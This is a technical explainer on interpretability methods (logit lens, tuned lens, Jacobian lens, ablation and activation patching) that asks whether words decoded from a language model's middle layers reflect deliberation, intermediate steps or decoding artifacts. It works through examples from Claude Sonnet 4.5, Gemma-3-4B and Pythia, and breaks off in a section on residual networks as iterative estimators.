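# Do the words decoded from a language model's middle layers show deliberation or decoding artifacts?

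## What a decoded middle-layer prediction is, and what would count as considering it

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model has a stack of layers, often several dozen, and its output depends on the state after the last one. Since 2020 researchers have also decoded the states after earlier layers into a ranked list of words for each layer. Many of those words never appear in the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model continued with "8", and its middle layers decoded to "spider".

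Researchers disagree about what these decoded words are. A word might be an alternative that the model weighed and dropped, a step toward its answer, information that is present in the model's internal state but unused by the rest of the computation, or a by-product of the decoding. The field's terminology does not settle the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, says in the caption to its diagram of the standard decoding method that users can see which tokens the model is "considering". The text that follows more carefully describes the decoded tokens as, at most, information that can be recovered from the state, which the model does not necessarily use.

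The output alone also cannot show whether a model deliberated. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) compares the problem to watching an agent turn left at a junction. The agent may have compared two routes, used a stored response to a familiar scene or followed a simple local rule, but an observer sees the same left turn in each case. Sion says deliberation involves examining candidate outcomes, evaluating them and choosing by comparing them. This report similarly defines deliberation as holding rival candidates at once and choosing between them based on what supports each.

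### From text to a probability for each word

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), their account of a browser tool for looking inside models. A lookup table supplies a starting vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. From then on the model keeps one vector per token position, and each layer adds something to it:

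h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

The vector h_ℓ is the hidden state at that position after layer ℓ; many papers call it the residual stream. The attention update brings in information only from the hidden states at the same position and earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network inside the layer, and its update depends only on the vector at the same position. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers.

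Each layer adds an update to the vector, so the hidden state is the sum of the starting vector and every update so far. A later update can cancel an earlier one, but an update that isn't canceled stays in the sum to the end, whether or not a later layer uses it.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix W_U with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so only the differences between logits matter. In a vocabulary of two tokens, the higher-scoring token gets a probability of 73% if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. To generate text, the model picks a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it to the input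 and runs again.

### The logit lens

Every hidden state in the stack has the same length as the final one, so the unembedding fits all of them. The logit lens applies it early. For the hidden state after layer ℓ it computes

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

and the tokens in order of probability form the readout. This is the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

The method comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input was the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. Very early layers decoded to nonsense or to words that had the right part of speech but little else to recommend them. Later layers gave better guesses, and the readouts were often close to the model's final distribution well before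 the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers moved to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", and the model's final prediction was a comma, while the abstract has "billion". The top guess was almost never the input token. nostalgebraist described the lens as a view of what GPT "believes" after each step, putting the word in quotation marks, and warned that the hidden state probably holds other information that a ranking of tokens would not reveal.

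The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens works. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vectors arbitrarily at every layer. Its outputs would be identical to GPT-2's, but its logit-lens readouts would make no sense. Ordinary transformers tend not to do this, probably because each layer adds to its input, which makes it easy to keep one coordinate system throughout, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. But in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens produced no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two open models of the period. Their tuned lens adds a trained linear map for each layer. The newer Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee and colleagues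 instead uses a map that reflects a hidden state's average effect on present and later outputs.

### Four things a decoded token can be

A decoded token is a decoding artifact if it appears because of the lens or by chance and does not reflect anything specific that the hidden state carries. A softmax over 50,000 tokens always ranks some token first, even when the unembedding does not fit the vector's coordinate system. Because training does not prepare the middle layers for the unembedding, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, limits its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers and treats the results only as a sign of decodability. Lenses that need fitting can add further artifacts because, according to *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the text researchers use to fit a lens can affect which tokens it shows. This is a serious problem for anyone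 who takes English tokens as proof that the computation runs in English.

A token can also reflect information that is encoded in the hidden state but unused, meaning that the answer does not depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts regardless of the task. They then replaced the Spanish direction in the hidden states with the French one. The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The continuation must draw on the passage's language in some form, but it does not use this particular copy of the information.

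An intermediate step is a result that the model computes and then uses to reach its answer. "Spider" is an example, because the output changed from "8" to "6" when Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider direction with the ant direction.

A rival candidate is a possible answer that the model represents alongside another possible answer to the same question. If the question is how many legs an animal has, "6" and "10" are rivals of "8", but "spider" is not, so a model that computes "spider" on the way to "8" has not thereby considered two answers. The usual heatmap makes this easy to forget because it shows the unspoken word and the final word in one column, the later above the earlier, as if they were competing. A readout from a counting task in the same work more plausibly contains rivals. While Claude silently counted the characters in a line of 40, its middle layers decoded to "forty",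 and 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty" were also present. We know from the prompt, not from the ranking, that these are all possible answers to one question.

### The same readouts from two different models

We can conclude little from a readout, as a small example without normalisation shows. The vocabulary is Paris and Rome, and each hidden state consists of their two scores, in that order. After the middle layer the state is (1, 2), so the logit lens gives Rome a probability of 73%. The last layer adds (3, 0), which makes the final state (4, 2), and the model outputs Paris with a probability of 88%.

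At least two models fit these readouts, so the readouts alone don't show that the language model thought of Rome and then changed its mind. In model A, the last layer adds (3, 0) whatever it receives. In model B, the last layer adds 1.5 times the Rome coordinate to the Paris coordinate, which is also 3 when the Rome coordinate is 2. We can tell the two apart by setting the Rome coordinate of the middle state to zero and then running the last layer.

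| | Middle state | Final state | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, untouched | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | 88% |
| Model B, untouched | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | 88% |
| Model A, Rome set to zero | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 98% |
| Model B, Rome set to zero | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 73% |

In model A the Paris score is still 4, so "Rome" had no influence on it, while in model B the score drops to 1, so "Rome" contributed to it. A researcher can't tell the two models apart from any readout of the original run. Across many prompts, the researcher could notice that model B's Paris score rises and falls with the Rome coordinate. But in a real hidden state thousands of coordinates vary together, so such a correlation wouldn't show which of them affected the score.

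The experimenter also has to choose what to measure. Paris remains the top word in all four rows, so a record of top words alone would suggest that the edit did nothing in either model. The probability of Paris changes in both models, but in model A it changes only because Rome's score has fallen. The score for Paris distinguishes the two models because the edit changes it only in model B.

### Changing a hidden state instead of reading it

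Setting the Rome coordinate to zero is an ablation, which means removing a direction or component from a hidden state to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for a network and that the average value over a dataset is a slightly better replacement. Either replacement can produce a hidden state unlike any that the network normally computes, and then we can learn little from a degraded output about what the component does.

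Activation patching lessens this problem by taking the replacement from another run of the same model. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the second, which outputs "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the second prompt with one hidden state replaced by its saved counterpart. If the output changes to "Paris", that one state was enough to change the answer. Lincroft and colleagues patched in the state from the token "Tower" after layer 20. Its readout ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, but the patched model output "Paris". A swap changes less than a patch does, because it exchanges one concept's direction for another's and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone.

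What patching tests depends on the direction of copying. Copying a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the behaviour needs the state. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If an output requires two components together, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one repairs the output, and corrupting one does no damage.

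Real networks contain components that can substitute for one another. When researchers ablate certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention step), other heads compensate. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the other heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. So even if an ablation changes little, the model may still use the information it removed. Patching is also limited, because it traces only what differs between the two prompts. The Colosseum experiment therefore cannot find the parts of the model that represent that the answer should be a city.

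Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a counterpart to the Paris and Rome example in a real model, Gemma-3-4B. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and the J-lens decodes "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the last token of the prompt. Across similar questions about American cities, swapping the state for another at the city's token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 trials. The same swap at the last token did so in at most 8%. When Texas was swapped for California at the last token of the Dallas question, the model output "California" instead of "Sacramento". The word at that position affected its own score, much as Rome does in model A, but the capital did not depend on it.

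### Four tests

Four questions sort the possibilities:

1. Does the token survive a change of lens and beat a matched baseline?
2. Does intervening on it change the output as predicted?
3. Do rivals coexist at the same position?
4. Does the choice between them depend on what speaks for each?

Only a token that passes all four tests shows deliberation. An intermediate step can pass the first two, but the last two require a rival, which it doesn't have.

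A matched baseline is a word of the same kind that would be wrong in this place. It tests whether a lens shows American states merely because the prompt asks about one. For "Texas", Zahedi and colleagues used a state from another question. At the city's token, this baseline state never entered the top five of either lens they tried, and at the last token it did so for at most 16% of questions at any layer.

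Good baselines are harder to find for options that a model did not choose. Sion tried to use a model's hidden states to decode the path it had not chosen in small symbolic worlds, but realised that a decoder able to identify the chosen path could work out the other by elimination. In pairs of worlds built to block this shortcut, accuracy was 52.1%, against 50% for guessing, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that the model represents no alternatives, because one decoder failing on one task would not prove that.

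Two lenses can decode the same information at different layers. At the city's token, the J-lens picked up the state from a median of layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. A token that only one lens shows isn't necessarily an artifact, but interventions are then needed to show that it isn't. A lens can also miss information that the model uses. In Gemma-3-4B, the J-lens decoded the word "comfortable", at its own token, to web-page formatting tags through layer 12. Yet on questions asking for a word's opposite, patching in the hidden state of a different word changed the answer accordingly 80% of the time.

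The intervention test requires an edit to change the output as predicted, because many edits will damage an output and damage alone is weak evidence. Replacing "spider" with "ant" should yield "6", and an edit of the same size in a random direction should not. In the trials with cities and capitals, random edits never redirected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a similar control to probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off hidden states. Ablating the features that a probe shared with the model flipped the output far more often than ablating equally many random features or features that only the probe relied on. Hidden states can also affect the output even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects, in which patching certain middle-layer states flipped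 the count although probes could recover little about the number from those states.

Two rival answers to a question coexist when both are present at the same position after the same layer. If "oreceptor" appeared at one layer and "oregressive" at a later one, that would be a revised guess. To count as present, the second-ranked answer in a readout must beat a baseline and respond to intervention independently of the first, because every ranking has a second place.

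The last question is the hardest to test. Every transformer ends by comparing scores, so if that were enough, every prediction would count as deliberation. Researchers have to show that a clue in favour of one candidate strengthens that candidate and that the choice shifts as a result. Model B would fail this test because more support for Rome widens Paris's lead. Raising its Rome coordinate from 2 to 5 raises the Paris score to 8.5, against 5 for Rome. In model A, Rome would win once its coordinate passed 4. But the example has no prompt and therefore no clues, so it can't show whether evidence for a city would raise that city's coordinate.

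One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues nearly meets the tests. The prompt listed past choices between two options, stated that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and asked for the next choice. Middle layers decoded to "repeat" after the good outcome and to "switch" after the bad one. Swapping the two strategies in the hidden states reversed the choice in both directions, so the strategies that the decoded words named helped determine the choice, and the choice depended on the reported outcome. But although the prompt named both strategies, only the one that fit the outcome was strongly present in the readout. The hidden state at that point carried a decision but not the alternative that the model would have had to weigh against it.

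## Three decoders reading the same hidden states

A lens that needs fitting can add its own words to a readout, so the choice of lens matters. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied three lenses to the same hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt was a two-hop question with the answer "red" and the unstated middle term Mars. From lower to higher layers, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth on. A researcher with only the tuned lens might conclude that the model had the answer well before the halfway point, while the J-lens readout suggests that the model reached it in steps.

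### The tuned lens

The logit lens decodes the hidden state at layer ℓ as if the later layers added zero to it. Belrose and colleagues argue in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that zero is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers add much the same vector for every input, the model may rely on that vector, which the logit lens leaves out. They therefore replace zero with a bias b_ℓ, a constant vector that they learn separately for each layer.

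Hidden states also change their coordinates gradually from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, an open model built for research, two coordinates with extremely large variation appear at layer 4 and dominate the states from there on. To correct for such changes, the tuned lens multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A_ℓ before adding the bias:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training changes only A_ℓ and b_ℓ. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q, which is the sum over all tokens of

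p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. The matrix starts as the identity, so training begins close to the logit lens. It runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning information that the model lacks.

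The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens does. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether each lens, averaged over a large text sample, gives every token the same probability as the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and the tuned lens by far less. On the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the larger model is 75 times the size. The logit lens's error matters to anyone who interprets a series of readouts as a change of mind, because a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that an observer can predict in advance, but logit-lens readouts do.

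Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that most influence the lens's output and ablated them in the model. This tended to change the model's output disproportionately too. The lens therefore uses information that matters to the model, but its tokens don't necessarily name what the state contains at that layer. For example, the spider direction matters to the output "8", so a lens that translated "spider" straight into "8" would pass this test.

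### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens is based on how a small nudge to the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ shifts the final hidden states at t and later positions. For a tiny nudge, the shift equals the nudge multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry of the matrix is the amount one final coordinate changes per unit of change in one middle coordinate.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, a method for interpreting features inside language models, write this matrix out layer by layer. Each layer adds an update to its input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix I plus the Jacobian of the update, here called U. For the last two layers of a model, the product is

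(I + U_2)(I + U_1) = I + U_1 + U_2 + U_2 U_1

Each term describes one way the nudge can reach the output. The term I carries it there unchanged, U_1 and U_2 each pass it through one layer's update, and U_2 U_1 passes it through both updates. The logit lens keeps only the I term.

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects how that prompt happens to use the state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onward:

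J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

The readout is then

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ were the identity, this lens would be the logit lens. The average keeps effects that recur across many contexts. Because it includes later positions, a word can rank highly when the model is disposed to output it later but not next. The lens is not trained to match the model's output on a given prompt.

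For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measure the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts. The amount of text matters less than the choice of layer, because a lens averaged over only ten sequences already recovered intermediate steps better than the other two lenses.

### Swapping one word for another

Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a vector as long as the hidden state and belongs to one token. It is that token's J-lens direction. To swap a source word s for a target word t, Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and compute

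c = V†h

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here c holds the amounts of v_s and v_t in the hidden state h, and σ swaps them. The formula replaces the original amounts with the swapped ones and leaves the part of h outside the plane spanned by v_s and v_t unchanged.

V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The swap uses it because the directions of related words overlap. Suppose the spider direction is (1, 0), the ant direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the relevant part of the hidden state is (3, 0), which is three units of spider and no ant. A plain dot product with the ant direction gives 1.8, as if ant were present. The pseudoinverse gives the correct amounts, 3 and 0. The swap changes these amounts to 0 and 3, so the state becomes three units of ant, or (1.8, 2.4).

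Zahedi and colleagues used a simpler swap for their edits on Gemma-3-4B. They used a dot product to measure only the hidden state's component along the old word's direction, removed that component, and added a multiple of its size along the new word's direction. In both versions, the researcher must first choose a lens to supply the directions.

### What the three lenses recovered

The two-hop question about Mars is one of six prompts that Gurnee and colleagues chose to illustrate how the lenses differ. On a prompt containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts, the logit lens gave mostly noise, and the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence. On a face drawn in keyboard characters, the tuned lens gave blank space. On the Mars question, the tuned lens still gave "Mars" in some layers, but ranked it below predictions of the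 output.

To measure how well each lens recovers intermediate concepts, they assembled six sets of prompts: two-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming poetry and typos. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that was a single token, was absent from the input and differed from the predicted output. They applied each lens at one chosen position and counted the concept as recovered at k if it was among the top k tokens at any layer. They scored each lens by the area under the curve of recovery rate against k, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

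The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the chosen position was a period or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the text's meaning. A lens gets credit for showing the right word at any layer, and the irrelevant words it shows elsewhere don't lower its score.

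The lenses also differed by depth:

| Layers (% of depth) | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Nothing meaningful | Nothing meaningful | Nothing meaningful |
| 38–58 | First intermediate steps | Mostly noise | Eventual output |
| 62–92 | Intermediate steps | Intermediate steps | Eventual output |
| Last few | Next token | Next token | Next token |

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the directions by intervention. On two-hop questions, ablating the J-lens direction of the intermediate word changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Part of this difference is expected because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on outputs. Swapping the intermediate word for another is a stricter test because it succeeds only if the model gives the answer that the new word implies. Swaps along J-lens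 directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions in all three Claude models tested.

Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar differences in a much smaller model. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the site of the AI company Hugging Face, compares the J-lens and the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26.

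Zahedi and colleagues tested the directions of the same two lenses on prompts that named a country and asked for its capital. They used the directions to swap the country for another in the hidden state at the country's token. At the best layer, the model then gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs with the J-lens directions, and for 2% with the logit-lens directions at the same layer. Random edits of the same size never produced the new capital. For products and the companies that make them, the rates were 45% and 16%.

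The logit lens was better for a different kind of edit. To make the model output a chosen word, Zahedi and colleagues pushed the state at the last token toward that word. Logit-lens directions worked for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 on, depending on the task, while J-lens directions reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30 on. The two directions for a given word are almost perpendicular in the early layers and become similar only near the top. The output layer turns the logit-lens direction into a score for the word, while the later layers usually convert the J-lens direction into the word. A failed swap along logit-lens directions is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

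### Why the best predictor misses the steps

The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's output. The tuned lens agreed best with the final distribution at every depth, and the J-lens agreed worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength of the J-lens, since it isn't meant to predict the output.

A small example without normalisation shows how a good prediction can hide a step. The vocabulary has two words, Mars and red, and each state lists their scores in that order. After a middle layer, the state is (2, 0) if the text implies Mars and (0, 0) if it doesn't. The last layer adds 4 to the score for red only if the score for Mars is above 1. If the text implies Mars, the final state is therefore (2, 4), and the model outputs "red" with a probability of 88%.

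A regression fits a line through pairs of middle and final states. Whenever the middle score for Mars is 2, the final score for red is 4, so the line adds two points of red for every point of Mars. It turns the middle scores for Mars and red, (2, 0), into (2, 4), which gives "red" a probability of 88%. This predicts the final state perfectly, but the middle state's own score for red is 0 because the layer that looks up the color hasn't run yet.

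The Jacobian gives a different result. If we nudge the Mars score from 2 to 2.01, the last layer still adds 4 to red, so the final score for Mars rises by 0.01 and the score for red doesn't change. The same is true when the Mars score is near 0. The average Jacobian therefore passes the Mars score through unchanged and adds nothing to red, and the J-lens reads "Mars" at 88%. The logit lens would give the same readout here because the example uses one coordinate system throughout.

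The tuned lens is a regression in this sense, though it minimises KL divergence rather than squared error. It learns which outputs tend to follow a state, including those that the later layers have yet to compute. The later layers also bring in information from other positions. If that information usually accompanies the current state, a regression includes its effect in the prediction from that state, while the Jacobian measures only the effect of changing the state itself.

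The contrast between regression and Jacobian is not absolute. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a mathematical analysis of the J-lens, show that the two coincide if hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. For a smooth function f of the hidden state h, the average Jacobian is then exactly the slope of the best least-squares line:

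average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

This result does not apply to the example because its Mars scores are always 0 or 2. If they followed a bell curve and the threshold were slightly smoothed, some would fall close to 1, where a tiny change can greatly affect the score for red. Those few steep slopes would raise the average Jacobian to the slope of the regression, and the J-lens would also skip ahead to "red". How well the J-lens separates steps from answers therefore depends on how a model's hidden states are distributed. The other difference remains, because the identity treats the output as a function of one state and leaves out what the model fetches from elsewhere.

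Some experimental evidence also supports this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues built another lens, the template lens, for words that span several tokens. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it, averaged the hidden states just before the word would appear, and computed the direction that best separates these states from those for other words. Like the tuned lens, this method relies on correlation, and in early layers it also sometimes showed the answer where the J-lens showed an intermediate step.

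### Common words in the early layers

Tuned-lens readouts from early layers are mostly words such as "the" and "of". Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, interpret these words as the model's guesses. In their "Guess-then-Refine" account, the early layers have gathered little context, so the model guesses words that are common in general, and the later layers replace them with words that fit the text.

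They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on passages from English Wikipedia that they cut off at random points. They sorted each model's vocabulary by frequency into four groups:

| Tokens by frequency rank | Share of the Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 23–25% |
| 11–100 | 16–20% |
| 101–1,000 | 16–21% |
| Over 1,000 | 35–40% |

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the readout's top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. Those ten made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Nearly 80% of these early top tokens had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was rare, it changed almost every time.

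The finding by Gurnee and colleagues on Sonnet 4.5 suggests a different source for such words. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix is practically the identity. When they removed the bias, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens. Its whole advantage as a predictor at those depths therefore came from the bias, a vector that is the same for every input. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens does not use the input there. If the same is true of the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the common words come from the lens and are not evidence of what the model predicts.

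Gupta and colleagues checked whether their lens favours common words. They found that the average probability it gives each token in early layers matches the average in the model's final output. But after training, a lens that ignored the hidden state and gave the same distribution for every input would also produce this match. The single distribution with the lowest average KL divergence from the model's final outputs is their average, so training would push the lens toward it.

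They also argue that a bias toward common words should appear at every layer, because they use the same training objective for all layers, whereas common words dominate only in the early ones. However, training favors relying on the constant only where a linear map can use little of the hidden state, which is most likely in early layers.

In another check, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training objective reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This result is harder to explain away, because a bias fitted to the reduced objective should not have favoured "the" much. One possible explanation is that common words have similar rows in the unembedding, so a bias vector that raises "a" and "of" also raises "the". Testing this would require reducing the weight of all the common words together.

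In Pythia-6.9B, the hidden state had some effect on the lens's top tokens, though possibly only as noise, so the conclusion that the lens ignores the input is also too strong. A bias alone would give the same top token for every passage, but nearly a quarter of the top tokens after the first layer were outside the ten most common.

Early guesses survive often enough to suggest that the early readouts contain some information about the passage. "The" makes up 4% to 5% of the text, or about a fifth of what the ten most common tokens cover together. If the model's final predictions have similar proportions, a lens that always showed "the" would match the final prediction about 6% of the time, but about 20% of the early top tokens from among these ten tokens survived to the last layer. This is a rough estimate, since a model's top predictions may favour "the" more than the text does.

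That information might be only the latest word. In the spider example from *J-Space*, the logit lens gave "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers shown, which began at layer 15. These are common words that can follow "has", the last word of the prompt, whatever the sentence is about. The logit lens has no trained bias, so they must have come from the hidden state. They could be guesses from "has" alone, but they also fit the whole sentence, so the example can't show whether the earlier words contributed. They also come from the middle of the model, not its first layers.

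Gupta and colleagues also report that some kinds of predicted words reach the top of the readout earlier than others. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top around layer 5 on average, in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. This does not help distinguish deliberation from decoding artifacts, because a fixed list of common words would have "the" near the top from the start and would produce the same order.

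A direct test would be to decode the bias b_ℓ without any hidden state and compare the result with the full readout for each passage. If the top tokens nearly always agreed, the common words would be an artifact. If the full readout matched the model's final prediction more often than the bias alone did, the hidden state would be adding information. Replacing the hidden state with one from another passage that ends in the same word would then show whether the readout depends on any context beyond that word. Gurnee and colleagues ran the reverse test on Sonnet 4.5, removing the bias instead of the hidden state. Gupta and colleagues don't report a bias-only readout for their four models, so the question remains open for those models.

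Even clear evidence that the early words are guesses would leave half of "Guess-then-Refine" untested, because "refine" implies that later layers start from the guess. To test this, one could ablate the direction for "the" in an early layer and check whether the later layers still produce "Mars". If they do, the guess is encoded but unused. Gupta and colleagues ran patching experiments, but on multiple-choice and sentiment questions, not on the common words.

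### Where the Jacobian lens fails

The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. On a question whose intermediate step was photosynthesis, its closest readout was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens readouts and swaps both got much worse as the intermediate word grew longer, while the template lens worked about equally well at all lengths. With the template lens, they swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". The same swap along the J-lens directions for the names' first tokens doesn't work. But the template lens also has artifacts. A few words ranked highly in a large share of transcripts unrelated to them, and Gurnee and colleagues removed those words from the lens's vocabulary.

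The J-lens also does worse on words with many meanings. In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues found that it ranked a country's name first or second at the name's own token from layer 1 on. For the words in their antonym and translation prompts, the typical rank at layer 4 was about 200. The more senses a dictionary database listed for a word (24 for "flat", one for "decorative"), the worse its rank tended to be. They attribute this to the averaging. A name has much the same effect in every context, so its effect survives the average, but an ambiguous word's effects differ until the context has settled its meaning. A J-lens swap worked for only one of 100 antonym pairs, in which replacing "undue" with "rural" changed the answer to "urban".

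In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, most J-lens readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers lack content the model could put into words or contain it in a form the lens can't decode. Yan and colleagues give a reason to suspect the lens. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they measured two errors: the part of the later computation that no linear map can capture, and the gap between the average Jacobian and the best linear map. Both errors increased with a layer's distance from the output. They explain why early readouts would be poor even if the content were there, but they don't show that it is. Some readouts from later layers are also unintelligible, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those are noise, concepts without a one-token name or content they failed to recognise.

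The J-lens also mixes words that the model is about to output with concepts that it may use later, so a readable word could be either. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs link a position to its own next-token prediction. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. When Yan and colleagues built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the intermediate concept appeared in the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. They also tried to separate the two kinds of content by leaving out each position's effect on its own output. That weakened the next-token predictions, as intended, but it also lowered the count for intermediate concepts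 to 15.0. We therefore can't tell from the lens alone whether a word is a step in the computation or just a word the model is about to output.

The J-lens has also predicted tokens poorly in small models. In GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at 33 of 34 layers, and fitting it on more text didn't help. That result is unsurprising, since the J-lens is also the worst of the three decoders at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. But in GPT-2 it was also worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where averaging over later positions should have given it an advantage. These tests measured only prediction, so they don't show whether the J-lens would find intermediate steps in GPT-2.

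## Answers that can be read before the last layer

The tuned lens often shows a model's final answer long before the last layer, as it did with "red" at 38% of Sonnet 4.5's depth. When this happens, a program could output the answer and skip the remaining layers to save computation, which is called early exit. One might also claim that the model has decided on its answer by the layer where that answer becomes readable.

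### Layers as successive estimates

The idea that layers improve a single estimate comes from image recognition. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) wanted to explain why residual networks still work well after layers are removed or reordered. In these networks, each block of layers adds an update to its input, as a transformer layer does. In experiments they cite, removing any layer from a 15-layer network of an older kind raised its error on a ten-class task to about 90%, the same as random guessing. Removing a layer from a residual network usually lowered accuracy only slightly, as did many reorderings of the layers. This would be strange if each layer built new features out of the previous layer's features.

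Greff and colleagues proposed that a group of successive blocks estimates the same features. The first block gives a rough value, and the others correct it. If a_k is block k's estimate of a feature and A is the value it converges to, the errors should cancel out over many inputs:

average of (a_k − A) = 0

They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. The average error was close to zero in three of the network's four groups of blocks, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The blocks in the fourth group tended to underestimate.

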